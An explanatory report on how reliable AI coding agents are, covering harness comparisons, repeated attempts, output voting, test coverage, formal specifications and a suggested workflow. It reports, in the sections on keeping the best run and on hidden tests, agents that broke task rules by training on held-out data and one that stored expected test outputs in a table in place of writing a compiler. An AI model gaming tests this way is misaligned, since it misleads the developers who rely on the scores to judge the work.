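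No harness was best on every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

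This agrees with Lewis's results for the largest window, because managing the context can't help much if the window rarely fills up. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, but the other two harnesses also failed most of those tasks, so running out of context was mostly a sign that the agent was already failing.

Some combinations of model and harness worked badly. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, where 34 of its runs ended because a response reached the output limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when this happens. But OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues' results for Devstral-2 show that a bad match between model and harness can lower scores even more.

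The harnesses differed more consistently in how much text they used. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. In Lewis's smallest window, Claude Code would have fewer than 4,000 tokens left for the work. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in solved tasks.

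SWE-bench tasks are short, so the study doesn't show how these harnesses compare on a project that fills a million-token window many times.

### Errors that remain when everything fits

A large enough window prevents runs from stopping early, and it removes the need for the summaries that lose rules and plans. It doesn't guarantee that a model will use the text correctly, as the earlier experiments with long prompts found. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, tested whether a harness can help with this. Two of their four tasks involve code:

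- In program tracing, the model receives 320 shuffled records, each with a function, an example input and its output. It has to follow an eight-step calculation by finding the right record for each step. The output of one step helps to determine the input of the next.
- In the search for program pairs, the model receives 200 programs, about 100,000 tokens in all, and has to find the five pairs that behave identically. Many of the others are near-copies that differ in a detail, such as counting values above a target instead of values equal to or above it.

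An answer counts only if it is completely right. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before GPT-6, scored as follows, with the cost per problem:

| Method | Program tracing | Program pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything in one prompt | 94%, $0.65 | 44%, $0.78 |
| OpenCode | 96%, $1.37 | 0%, $5.41 |
| Mini-SWE-agent | 88%, $1.02 | 42%, $1.34 |
| ReAct, with a tool that searches by meaning | 82%, $0.87 | 52%, $2.68 |
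| RLM, which splits the text among further model calls | 76%, $1.47 | 2%, $7.86 |

With all 200 programs in the prompt, the model still failed to find all five pairs more than half the time. This all-or-nothing score understates how well the model finds individual pairs, since a model that finds each pair 85% of the time, independently of the others, finds all five only 44% of the time. But a developer who needs to find every copy of the `drag` formula also needs a complete result.

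A harness helped a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, on one task but not on another. The model scored 0% on program tracing when it read everything at once and 92% in OpenCode, where it could search for each output in turn. On program pairs it scored 0% with every method. Searching helps when the agent has an exact value to search for. Finding the pairs requires judging whether two differently written programs do the same thing, and in this test no method of managing the context made up for the model's weakness at that.

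A large window can even preserve an error. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) uses "context poisoning" to mean a false statement that enters the context and keeps influencing the model. In the example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing the original *Pokémon Red*, in which the player has to give a thirsty guard lemonade. The model spent many hours looking for tea, which is the drink in a later version but isn't in this one. A larger window would have kept the mistake in the context for longer. Deleting old text might have removed it, just as deletion reduced self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

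## Do repeated attempts give a dependable result?

A session that starts from scratch isn't affected by false statements in another session's context. Since runs of the same task often end differently, a developer could also run it five times and keep the best result. This works only if at least one attempt succeeds and the developer can tell which one. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on how the agent's failures are spread across tasks, which an average score doesn't show.

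### Two agents that succeed 70% of the time

Suppose one agent has a 70% chance of completing any task in a set of 100 on each attempt. Another always completes 70 of the tasks and never completes the other 30. Both have a pass@1 of 70%. The first agent fails a task five times in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. The second agent completes the same 70 tasks no matter how many attempts it gets.

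| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| Always completes 70 tasks, never the other 30 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Running the first agent several times is the better choice for a user who can recognise a correct program. Without that ability, the user gains nothing from running either agent five times instead of once.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test points, made up of 16 Java programming scenarios tried with both a neutral and an irritable simulated user. The agent passed the automatic checks on all five runs for 15 points (a pass^5 of 46.9%), on only some runs for 16, and on none for one. Its average was 72.5%, close to that of the two imaginary agents. It passed at least once on 31 points (a pass@5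 of 96.9%), so retrying would have helped a great deal.

Podivilov and colleagues chose GLM-5.1 because they expected its results to vary between runs, so a stronger model might have fewer mixed results. GLM-5.1's overall quality score, which combined the checks with grades from another language model, had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100 across the five runs, even though half of the test points changed result.

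In another experiment, GPT-5 was more like the second agent. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 solved an average of 44% of the tasks per run. If its chance of success had been 44% on every task, it would have solved 94% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 62%, because it failed 19 of the 50 tasks every time.

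### Mistakes that every attempt repeats

Repeated attempts at a task aren't independent, because they share the same model, request and starting files. In one of Mehta's tasks, Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, silently changed the type of certain arrays when a user added them to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, a change of four lines. In all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread the issue as a request to keep the old behaviour and add a warning about it, so a sixth run would very probably have failed too. GPT-5 misread the issue in the same way.

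Mehta also reports that the wrong edits on repeatedly failed tasks resembled each other far more than edits for unrelated tasks did. This is weak evidence of a shared misreading, since any two attempts at the same bug are likely to change the same part of the code. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the agents had to state their understanding of the bug before editing, which was meant to prevent misreadings. GPT-5's score went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%, changes small enough to be chance. Presumably, a model that has misunderstood the bug writes down its misunderstanding.

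The benchmark itself may cause some of the repeated failures. OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks they examined, usually tests that rejected correct solutions. An agent will fail such a task on every attempt unless it happens to guess the detail the test requires.

The strongest current models also repeat mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The chance that they would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all, averaged only 86%. Three of the 18 models scored as follows:

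| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 answers in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra makes nearly all its errors on questions that it gets wrong every time. Counting a question as correct if any of four tries is right raises its score by only a tenth of a point over a single try. If its errors fell at random, at least one of the four tries would almost always be right, and all four would be right only 91.5% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, gains more than ten points from the extra tries. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong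 on others.

The models answered each question in a single response without tools, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misjudging an image. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. Because of this selection, and because the test wasn't about coding, the percentages don't carry over to programs, though the gap between being right once and being right every time probably does.

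*SpecPath* (2026) looked for a similar gap in code. It gave coding agents the same final specification either directly or through a longer history, such as a series of revisions. The average score hardly changed. But when an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one equivalent version more than a third of the time. Chance variation between runs may explain some of these failures, but one success with one version is still weak evidence that an agent can do the job.

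Results can be consistent across runs and still be poor. In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the documentation, error handling and style of existing code without changing what it did. One of the eight combinations of model and harness had an average improvement of 0.0 in all five runs.

### Keeping the best of several runs

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports the most thorough test of repeated attempts, with 584 runs of coding agents on one machine-learning task. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The training data were 100,000 flights from 2005. The agent could measure its progress on 100,000 flights from 2006, and the researchers scored the finished program on a million other 2006 flights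 that no agent had seen.

The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing would score 0.5. The original program scored 0.7148. The main experiment paired three harnesses (Pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under the same settings.

Scores varied more between identical runs than between pairings. The average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation within a single pairing was 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker harness scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

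Keeping the best run still worked well. The researchers calculated what would happen if a team made several attempts, rejected any that broke the task's rules, and kept the one that did best on the flights the agents could use:

| Attempts | Unlucky result (5th percentile) | Typical result (median) | Lucky result (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
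| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

Making three attempts instead of one raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the whole spread between the pairings. The next seven attempts added 0.0055. Going from one attempt to ten raised the unlucky result by 0.0240 and the lucky one by 0.0076, so the main benefit was protection against a bad run.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, and they included the seven highest scores, so it was essential to reject them before choosing a run by its score. Five trained on the flights that the agents were supposed to use only for measuring progress. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they had to predict, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. The best of the ten scored 0.8293, compared with 0.7695 for the best run that kept to the rules. If a team had just picked the highest score, more attempts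 would have made it more likely to choose a program that broke the rules.

The improvement also shrank on newer data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the finished programs on the same 2005 flights and scored them on a million flights from 2007. The average gain over the original program, across the 446 runs that kept to the rules, fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092. All 446 had beaten the original program on the 2006 flights, but 33 did worse than it on the 2007 flights. The benefit of taking the best of three attempts fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The researchers didn't test why, but both the agents and the choice of the best attempt had relied on scores from 2006, which favours programs that happen to suit that year.

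This task suits repeated attempts. Its goal is hard to misunderstand, almost any competent change brings some improvement, and the best attempt can be identified using a hundred thousand flights with known outcomes. When an agent fixes a bug, the best attempt has to be identified using tests instead, and the quality of the tests limits how reliable that choice can be.

### Voting on what programs do

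A developer who can't tell which of several generated programs is correct can run them all on the same inputs and choose one that gives the most common results. This method compares results rather than text because correct programs rarely have the same text.

Suppose a model writes five programs to find the median of a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, all five return 2. Given 1, 2, 3, 4, three return 2.5 and two return 3. A majority vote on the outputs selects one of the three, which is correct because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two. If every test list had an odd length, the five programs would look identical, and selecting a correct one would be a matter of luck. If four of the five had the bug, the vote would select a wrong program.

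In *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), a small model wrote 64 programs for each programming problem in the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The method discards programs that crash and picks the one whose outputs agree most often with those of the others. On average, a single program was right 30.8% of the time, while the program chosen by the vote was right 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 was right on 48.9% of the problems, so the vote achieved a little over half of the gain possible from choosing among them. The vote used the benchmark's own test inputs, which a developer with a new problem wouldn't have. Launer and colleagues also found that the programs often agreed on wrong answers.

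The choice of inputs matters more than the voting rule. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) tested three voting rules with Gemini models on short Python problems in *Semantic Voting*. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rules chose a correct program 86–87% of the time when the only inputs were the examples in the problem description. This rose to 96–98% when a model first listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then wrote several of each. With the same inputs, the three rules never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

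Voting may add nothing when a model is already good at the task. Jiang and colleagues used the same model to generate 50 programs for each problem in another set of easy problems. In one setting, the programs chosen by voting were right about 92% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the first program that was valid Python.

Using different models should make shared mistakes less common, but it doesn't eliminate them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Coding agents made 69 attempts at the program, using 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

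Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but they used the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. Switching programming languages didn't prevent the mistake. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

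When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very bad program had caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two sound programs can always outvote it. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, probably because most of them contained at least two programs with the same mistake.

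Voting also requires results that a computer can compare. Rounding can make two correct simulations disagree in the last digits, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Jiang and colleagues, for example, rounded to six decimal places. A simulation that draws random numbers may need a statistical comparison. For a choice such as how to divide a program into modules, there may be no output to compare.

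### What extra attempts cost

Three attempts cost about three times as much as one and also require choosing between the results. In Mehta's experiment, making three attempts per task instead of one raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 65% to 74%. Each attempt cost $3.26, so each additional solved task cost roughly $70. GPT-5's score rose from 44% to 58% at $0.62 per attempt, or roughly $9 for each additional solved task. Both estimates hold only if the tests always identify a successful attempt.

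Several attempts with a cheap model can be better value than one with an expensive model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the flight task another 156 times with GLM-5.3, which is larger than GLM-5.3 Flash. At list prices, a run cost about $9.50 with the larger model and $0.62 with the smaller one. On the 2006 flights, one attempt with the larger model typically scored 0.7482, while the best of three with the smaller model typically scored 0.7473, and those three attempts cost under $2 in total. Repeated attempts at a whole system can be expensive. Three complete versions of Carlini's compiler would have cost nearly $60,000.

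Working out which of two systems is better takes far more runs than finding one good program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a standard approximation for the number of runs needed of each system:

n = 16 × SD² / gap²

Here SD is the standard deviation between identical runs, and gap is the true difference between the systems' averages. With this many runs, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The larger GLM model was better by 0.0091 on average, with an SD of about 0.0104, so detecting this gap would take 21 runs of each model. With one run of each, the smaller model did better 28% of the time. Distinguishing the best of the three harnesses from the worst would take 39 runs of each with the larger model and 113 with the smaller one, because the gaps between harnesses were narrower.

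Small comparisons easily produce false winners. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Jarmak describes a comparison of two agent set-ups on five tasks. After a single run, one set-up led by 0.054 overall because it led by 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each set-up, the overall lead was 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero, and the two had identical scores on that task.

Pass-or-fail results need even more runs, because each one contains little information. If one agent completes a task 70% of the time and another 80%, SD² is about 0.19 and the gap is 0.1, so the formula gives about 300 runs of each agent. A developer comparing agents will usually learn more by running both on many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even a full benchmark needs several runs to reveal a small difference.

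## Can checks make the code fit for precise technical work?

Repeated runs show how often an agent succeeds, but someone who needs a numerical simulation has to know whether one particular program is right. How much a check can help depends on the task more than on the field:

| Field | The answer proves itself | Tests cover part of the behaviour | No cheap check exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical methods | A root of an equation | A library of matrix routines | A simulation of something nobody has measured |
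| Cryptography | The factors of a number | A program that encrypts files | Whether that program leaks its key |
| Data analysis | Two records with the same identifier | A program that reads many file formats | An estimate of an unknown quantity |
| Control software | A route that avoids every mapped obstacle | A thermostat | A response to a fault that has never happened |

### Answers that prove themselves

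In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit product of two large primes. RSA encryption is secure only as long as such products are too hard to factor when they have enough digits. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and the job took ten days and about 30 years of chip time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is an average of about 1,100 chips at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the chips would otherwise have been idle.

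Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them, without reading Claude's code or trusting ten days of calculation. A computer can do the multiplication in far less than a second. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as the number RSA-896 does.

Suppose the software had been so unreliable that nine attempts in ten produced wrong factors. Every wrong pair would have failed the multiplication, so Weis would have needed ten attempts on average. At ten days each, the work would have taken about a hundred days, but Weis would not have accepted a wrong answer. In the earlier formula for accepted errors, a check that catches everything makes the error rate of accepted answers zero, however bad the model is. Random mistakes then only delay the result. If every attempt repeats the same mistake,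 the job never finishes, but it still doesn't produce a false result.

Multiplying the factors together confirms that they are correct, but the program that found them could still fail on the next number. This check is enough when only one answer is needed, but anyone who needs the program to work on new inputs has to check the program as well.

Computer-checked proofs work in the same way. When agents wrote the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, Lean could reject a false step no matter how an agent had arrived at it. Mathematicians could also read the short statement of the theorem and confirm that it was the right one, but software requirements are rarely that short.

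In numerical work, substituting an answer back into the equations is a less certain proof that it is correct, because the check has to allow for rounding error. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1 and y = 1. A program that returns x = 2 and y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001. If the check allows an error of 0.001, it accepts this answer, although both values are wrong by 1. Numerical analysts call such equations ill-conditioned, and standard software can warn about them if someone requests the warning.

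### Tests that cover part of the behaviour

Most programs have to handle far more inputs than anyone can test. An agent can also deliver a wrong program with no sign of trouble. In the experiment with five runs of each of 50 tasks, Mehta also measured how often this happens, by comparing the share of runs in which an agent delivered a patch with the share in which the patch passed the hidden tests. The last column follows from the other two:

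| Model | Runs that delivered a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Delivered patches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 82% |

Gemini delivered the fewest patches, but its patches were the most likely to be right. On one task it kept rereading the same files until it reached the 250-step limit. That wasted money, but the user could see that it had failed.

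Mehta uses the term "silent semantic failure" for a task on which all five runs deliver a patch and none of the patches works. This happened on 33 of the 50 tasks with Llama 4, 19 with GPT-5, 7 with Claude and 4 with Gemini. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test before editing anything, it had 16 silent semantic failures instead of 19, but its overall score stayed at 44%. Writing the test first helped in three of the five projects the tasks came from and hurt in the other two.

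Agents also changed code that was already right. Mehta applied the correct fix to ten tasks before giving the agents the original bug reports. Every model edited the correct code in at least 60% of its runs, and the worst did so in about 90%. A scientist who asks an agent to find the error in a correct simulation may therefore end up with a faulty one.

The models in this experiment are no longer the best, and the benchmark's faulty tests must have caused some of the failures. But tests can also accept wrong patches. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to Claude Opus 4.8, and 425 of the model's patches passed the hidden tests. They then had a language model write new tests, looking for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the project's own fix. It found them for 134 of the 425 patches, nearly a third. Some of these differences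 may be harmless, because a bug report often leaves details unspecified. The search may also have missed real errors.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied how this problem grows with program size. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which try one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification passes both sets.

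All the agents learned to pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed a large share of the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with program size. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The gap never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

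A likely reason is that the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The number of tests needed to try each feature separately grows only tenfold, while the number of pairs that can interfere grows 110-fold.

In one case, an agent wrote a database in which separate pieces of code joined tables, grouped rows and filtered the groups. Each piece passed its own tests. But when a request used all three, the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join. The program passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

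Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", a term for scoring well on a measure without doing what it is supposed to measure. Most of the failures they examined were like the database, with no sign of cheating. One exception was an agent that had to write a C compiler but instead stored the expected outputs of the test programs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the harness selected versions by visible score, it kept this one and discarded a real compiler that had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

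Adding tests of combined features helped with some programs, cutting the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database task. But it widened the gap by 25 points for the C compiler, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many demands on closely connected code.

Tests can also leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues ran their hidden tests on the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote, and it passed 83%. It correctly compiled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined features. It failed mostly on invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a call with three inputs to a function that takes two. The large public test collection it had passed before has no tests of whether a compiler rejects invalid programs.

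### A simulation with nothing to compare it with

Suppose a scientist asks for a program that simulates a ball thrown straight up through air. Gravity slows the ball by 9.81 metres per second every second, and air resistance changes its speed at a rate of k × v², where v is the speed. Let k be 0.0245 per metre, which is roughly right for a tennis ball and gives it a top falling speed of 20 metres per second. The agent writes this line for the acceleration, counting upwards as positive:

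`a = -g - k * v**2`

The line is correct while the ball rises, because gravity and air resistance both pull it down. When the ball falls, air resistance should push it up, but the square of a negative velocity is positive, so the program still subtracts the resistance and makes the ball fall faster. The correct line uses `v * abs(v)`, which changes sign when the ball starts to fall.

With a launch speed of 20 metres per second, the faulty program runs without an error message and gives the right maximum height, 14.1 metres. But it has the ball land after 3.2 seconds instead of 3.4, at 20 metres per second instead of 14.1. A ball that lands at its launch speed looks right to anyone who remembers school physics, where problems usually ignore air resistance. Smaller time steps don't help, because the program would only solve the wrong equation more precisely.

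Physics offers several checks that don't need the true answer:

| Check | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram, from the top to the ground | Falls from 139 to 100 joules | Rises from 139 to 200 joules |
| Landing speed with no air (k = 0) | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Landing speed after a drop from 100 metres | 19.9 m/s | 231 m/s |
| Landing speed from a separately derived formula | 14.1 m/s | 20 m/s |

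The energy check follows from a conservation law. Air resistance can only take energy from the ball, so if the ball's energy rises, the program must be wrong. This check works at every step of a run and needs only a small tolerance for rounding.

The next two checks are limiting cases, extreme inputs for which the right answer is known. The case with no air misses the error, because setting k to zero removes the faulty term. The long drop exposes it, because the ball should approach its top falling speed of 20 metres per second. A limiting case is useful only if it exercises the part of the code that might be wrong.

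The last check is to compare the program with an independent second implementation. This simple problem has an exact formula, v₀ / √(1 + v₀²/v_t²), where v₀ is the launch speed and v_t the top falling speed. For a harder problem, somebody would have to write a second program. If the same model writes both, it may make the mistake of squaring the speed both times, just as most of the faulty missile-defence programs shared one geometrical mistake.

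A wrong unit can be harder to find. Suppose the data file gives the launch speed as 72 kilometres per hour, which is 20 metres per second. A program with the correct line for the acceleration reads it as 72 metres per second, and the ball now rises 53.7 metres. Its energy still falls throughout the flight, and every limiting case is still correct, because the program correctly simulates a much harder throw. Comparing the result with a measurement would reveal the mistake, as would a second program that reads the data file independently, or software that attaches a unit to every number.

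### What types and constrained decoding guarantee

A type checker examines a program without running it and checks that every operation gets the kind of value it requires. It can cover all thirty calls to `drag`, but if speed and density are both ordinary numbers, it accepts them in either order. If a developer defines `Speed` and `Density` as separate types, the checker will report every call that swaps them. It would still miss the ball's sign error, because `v**2` and `v * abs(v)` have the same type and even the same unit.

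Constrained decoding applies rules of this kind while the model is writing. At each step, the software rejects tokens that could not lead to a valid program, so the model must choose another. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applied TypeScript's type rules and reduced compilation errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and by 52.1% on a second set of short problems. More of the programs also passed their tests.

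In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on the same six models and found that it usually made the programs worse. At a temperature of 0.1, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 72.3% of the HumanEval problems with the constraint and 82.3% without it.

The constraint caused problems because it covered only part of the language. TypeScript lets a function call another defined later in the file, but the constraint software did not. In one problem, the model started to write a call to `isPalindrome`, which it was going to define later. The software blocked the name after its first two letters, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program had no type errors but gave wrong answers. On other runs, the model got stuck repeating itself. Biagiola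 and colleagues also ran the constraint software on 4,231 programs that a small model had written without the constraint and the ordinary compiler had accepted. The software rejected 982 of them.

The best model's unconstrained programs already compiled 98.1% of the time, so eliminating every remaining compilation error could have added at most 1.9 points to its score. The method did help with TOML, a simple language for configuration files, where the constraint could cover every rule. The gain was only 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters but as much as 54% for one with 2 billion. Constrained decoding is therefore a good way to get correctly formatted files from small models, but it does not prevent errors such as a wrong sign in a formula.

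### Proofs, and the specifications behind them

Formal verification covers every permitted input, while tests cover only the inputs tried. Somebody writes a specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it. The proof does not rule out errors or omissions in the specification itself.

For the thrown ball, a specification might require that the landing speed never exceeds the launch speed. This is true of any real ball, but also of the faulty program, in which the two speeds are always equal, so a proof would succeed. A specification that the energy never increases would rule out the error.

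Ma and colleagues tested how much specifications help on real software. They used language models to write a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with the project's correct fix in view, and put each one through many checks. Claude Opus 4.8 then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help. The ranges cover three verification systems:

| What the model received besides the issue | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
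|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification removed about two thirds of the failures, but one that the model wrote itself brought no improvement. The correct specification was written from the correct fix, so it may have helped partly by supplying details that the issue had left out.

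The model's own specifications were often incomplete. When Ma and colleagues had it write specifications without attempting the repair, between 46% and 61% passed an audit, depending on the verifier. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases on average, was covering only some of the behaviour the issue required. A proof then leaves the rest unchecked. For the ball, this would be like specifying the ascent but not the descent, where the error is.

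Specifications can also copy mistakes from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on 1,403 C programs, giving them a written requirement and code that might be wrong. Some wrong programs passed verification because the model had written a weak specification or had followed the code instead of the requirement. Better prompts didn't fully solve the problem. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that ordinary verification tools are little help here because they compare the program with the specification and can't determine what the user meant.

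Proofs about existing software also depend on assumptions. Ma and colleagues verified only the changed code and assumed certain properties of the functions it calls. They tested these assumptions on many inputs but did not prove them. The verifiers couldn't always work on the original Python, so a proof could be about a translation instead, which language models had compared with the patch.

In one of their examples, which finds the edges of a plot, the proof treats coordinates as exact fractions, but Python normally rounds them. Rounding hardly matters when a program only compares numbers, but a simulation that adds up millions of rounded steps could drift far from the exact result. A proof about exact numbers wouldn't cover this drift, so numerical work needs a separate limit on the rounding error.

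### Matching each precaution to an error

These results suggest a way of working for someone who wants a coding agent to write, say, a flight simulation.

The work should start with small components whose inputs, outputs and physical units are fixed before the agent writes any code. This prevents contradictions such as the swapped inputs to `drag`, especially if a type checker enforces the interfaces. Small components are also easier to test. But components that work separately can fail when combined, as happened with the database that passed all its visible tests, so the project also needs early tests that run several components together.

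Rules that apply to the whole program, such as "all angles are in radians", belong in the project's guidance file, where compaction can't remove them. Adding a test as well is safer, in case the model overlooks the rule. The test could confirm, for example, that rotating a northward arrow clockwise by π/2 makes it point east.

Somebody should write the main checks from the requirements, without looking at the code. This is the best protection against misunderstandings that every attempt would repeat and specifications that copy a faulty program. A physicist can read a page of checks on energy and limiting cases much faster than 10,000 lines of code. The agent should see enough of the tests to find its mistakes, but the developer should hide some of them, since an agent can't store the answers to tests it has never seen.

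Each unit should get a fresh session and a written handoff, so that earlier mistakes don't influence the new code. A repair session should also start with a failing test. Without one, the agent may "fix" code that was already correct.

Repeated runs address errors that vary between attempts. When the correct outputs of a unit of code aren't known, the developer can ask two or three different models to write it independently and compare the results on many inputs. Any difference points to an error or an unclear requirement. Agreement is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because models share some mistakes.

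Finally, the developer should record the model's exact name, the harness version, the sampling settings, the prompts and the output of every command. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a later change in the results comes from a new prompt or a new model. Even with this record, it may not be possible to generate the same code again. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names and harness versions in their experiment, but note that companies can change what runs behind a hosted model at any time. The finished programs were much more stable than the process that produced them. When the researchers retrained some of them, the scores changed by no more than about 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth of the typical variation between runs. The code and its checks are therefore the most important things to keep.
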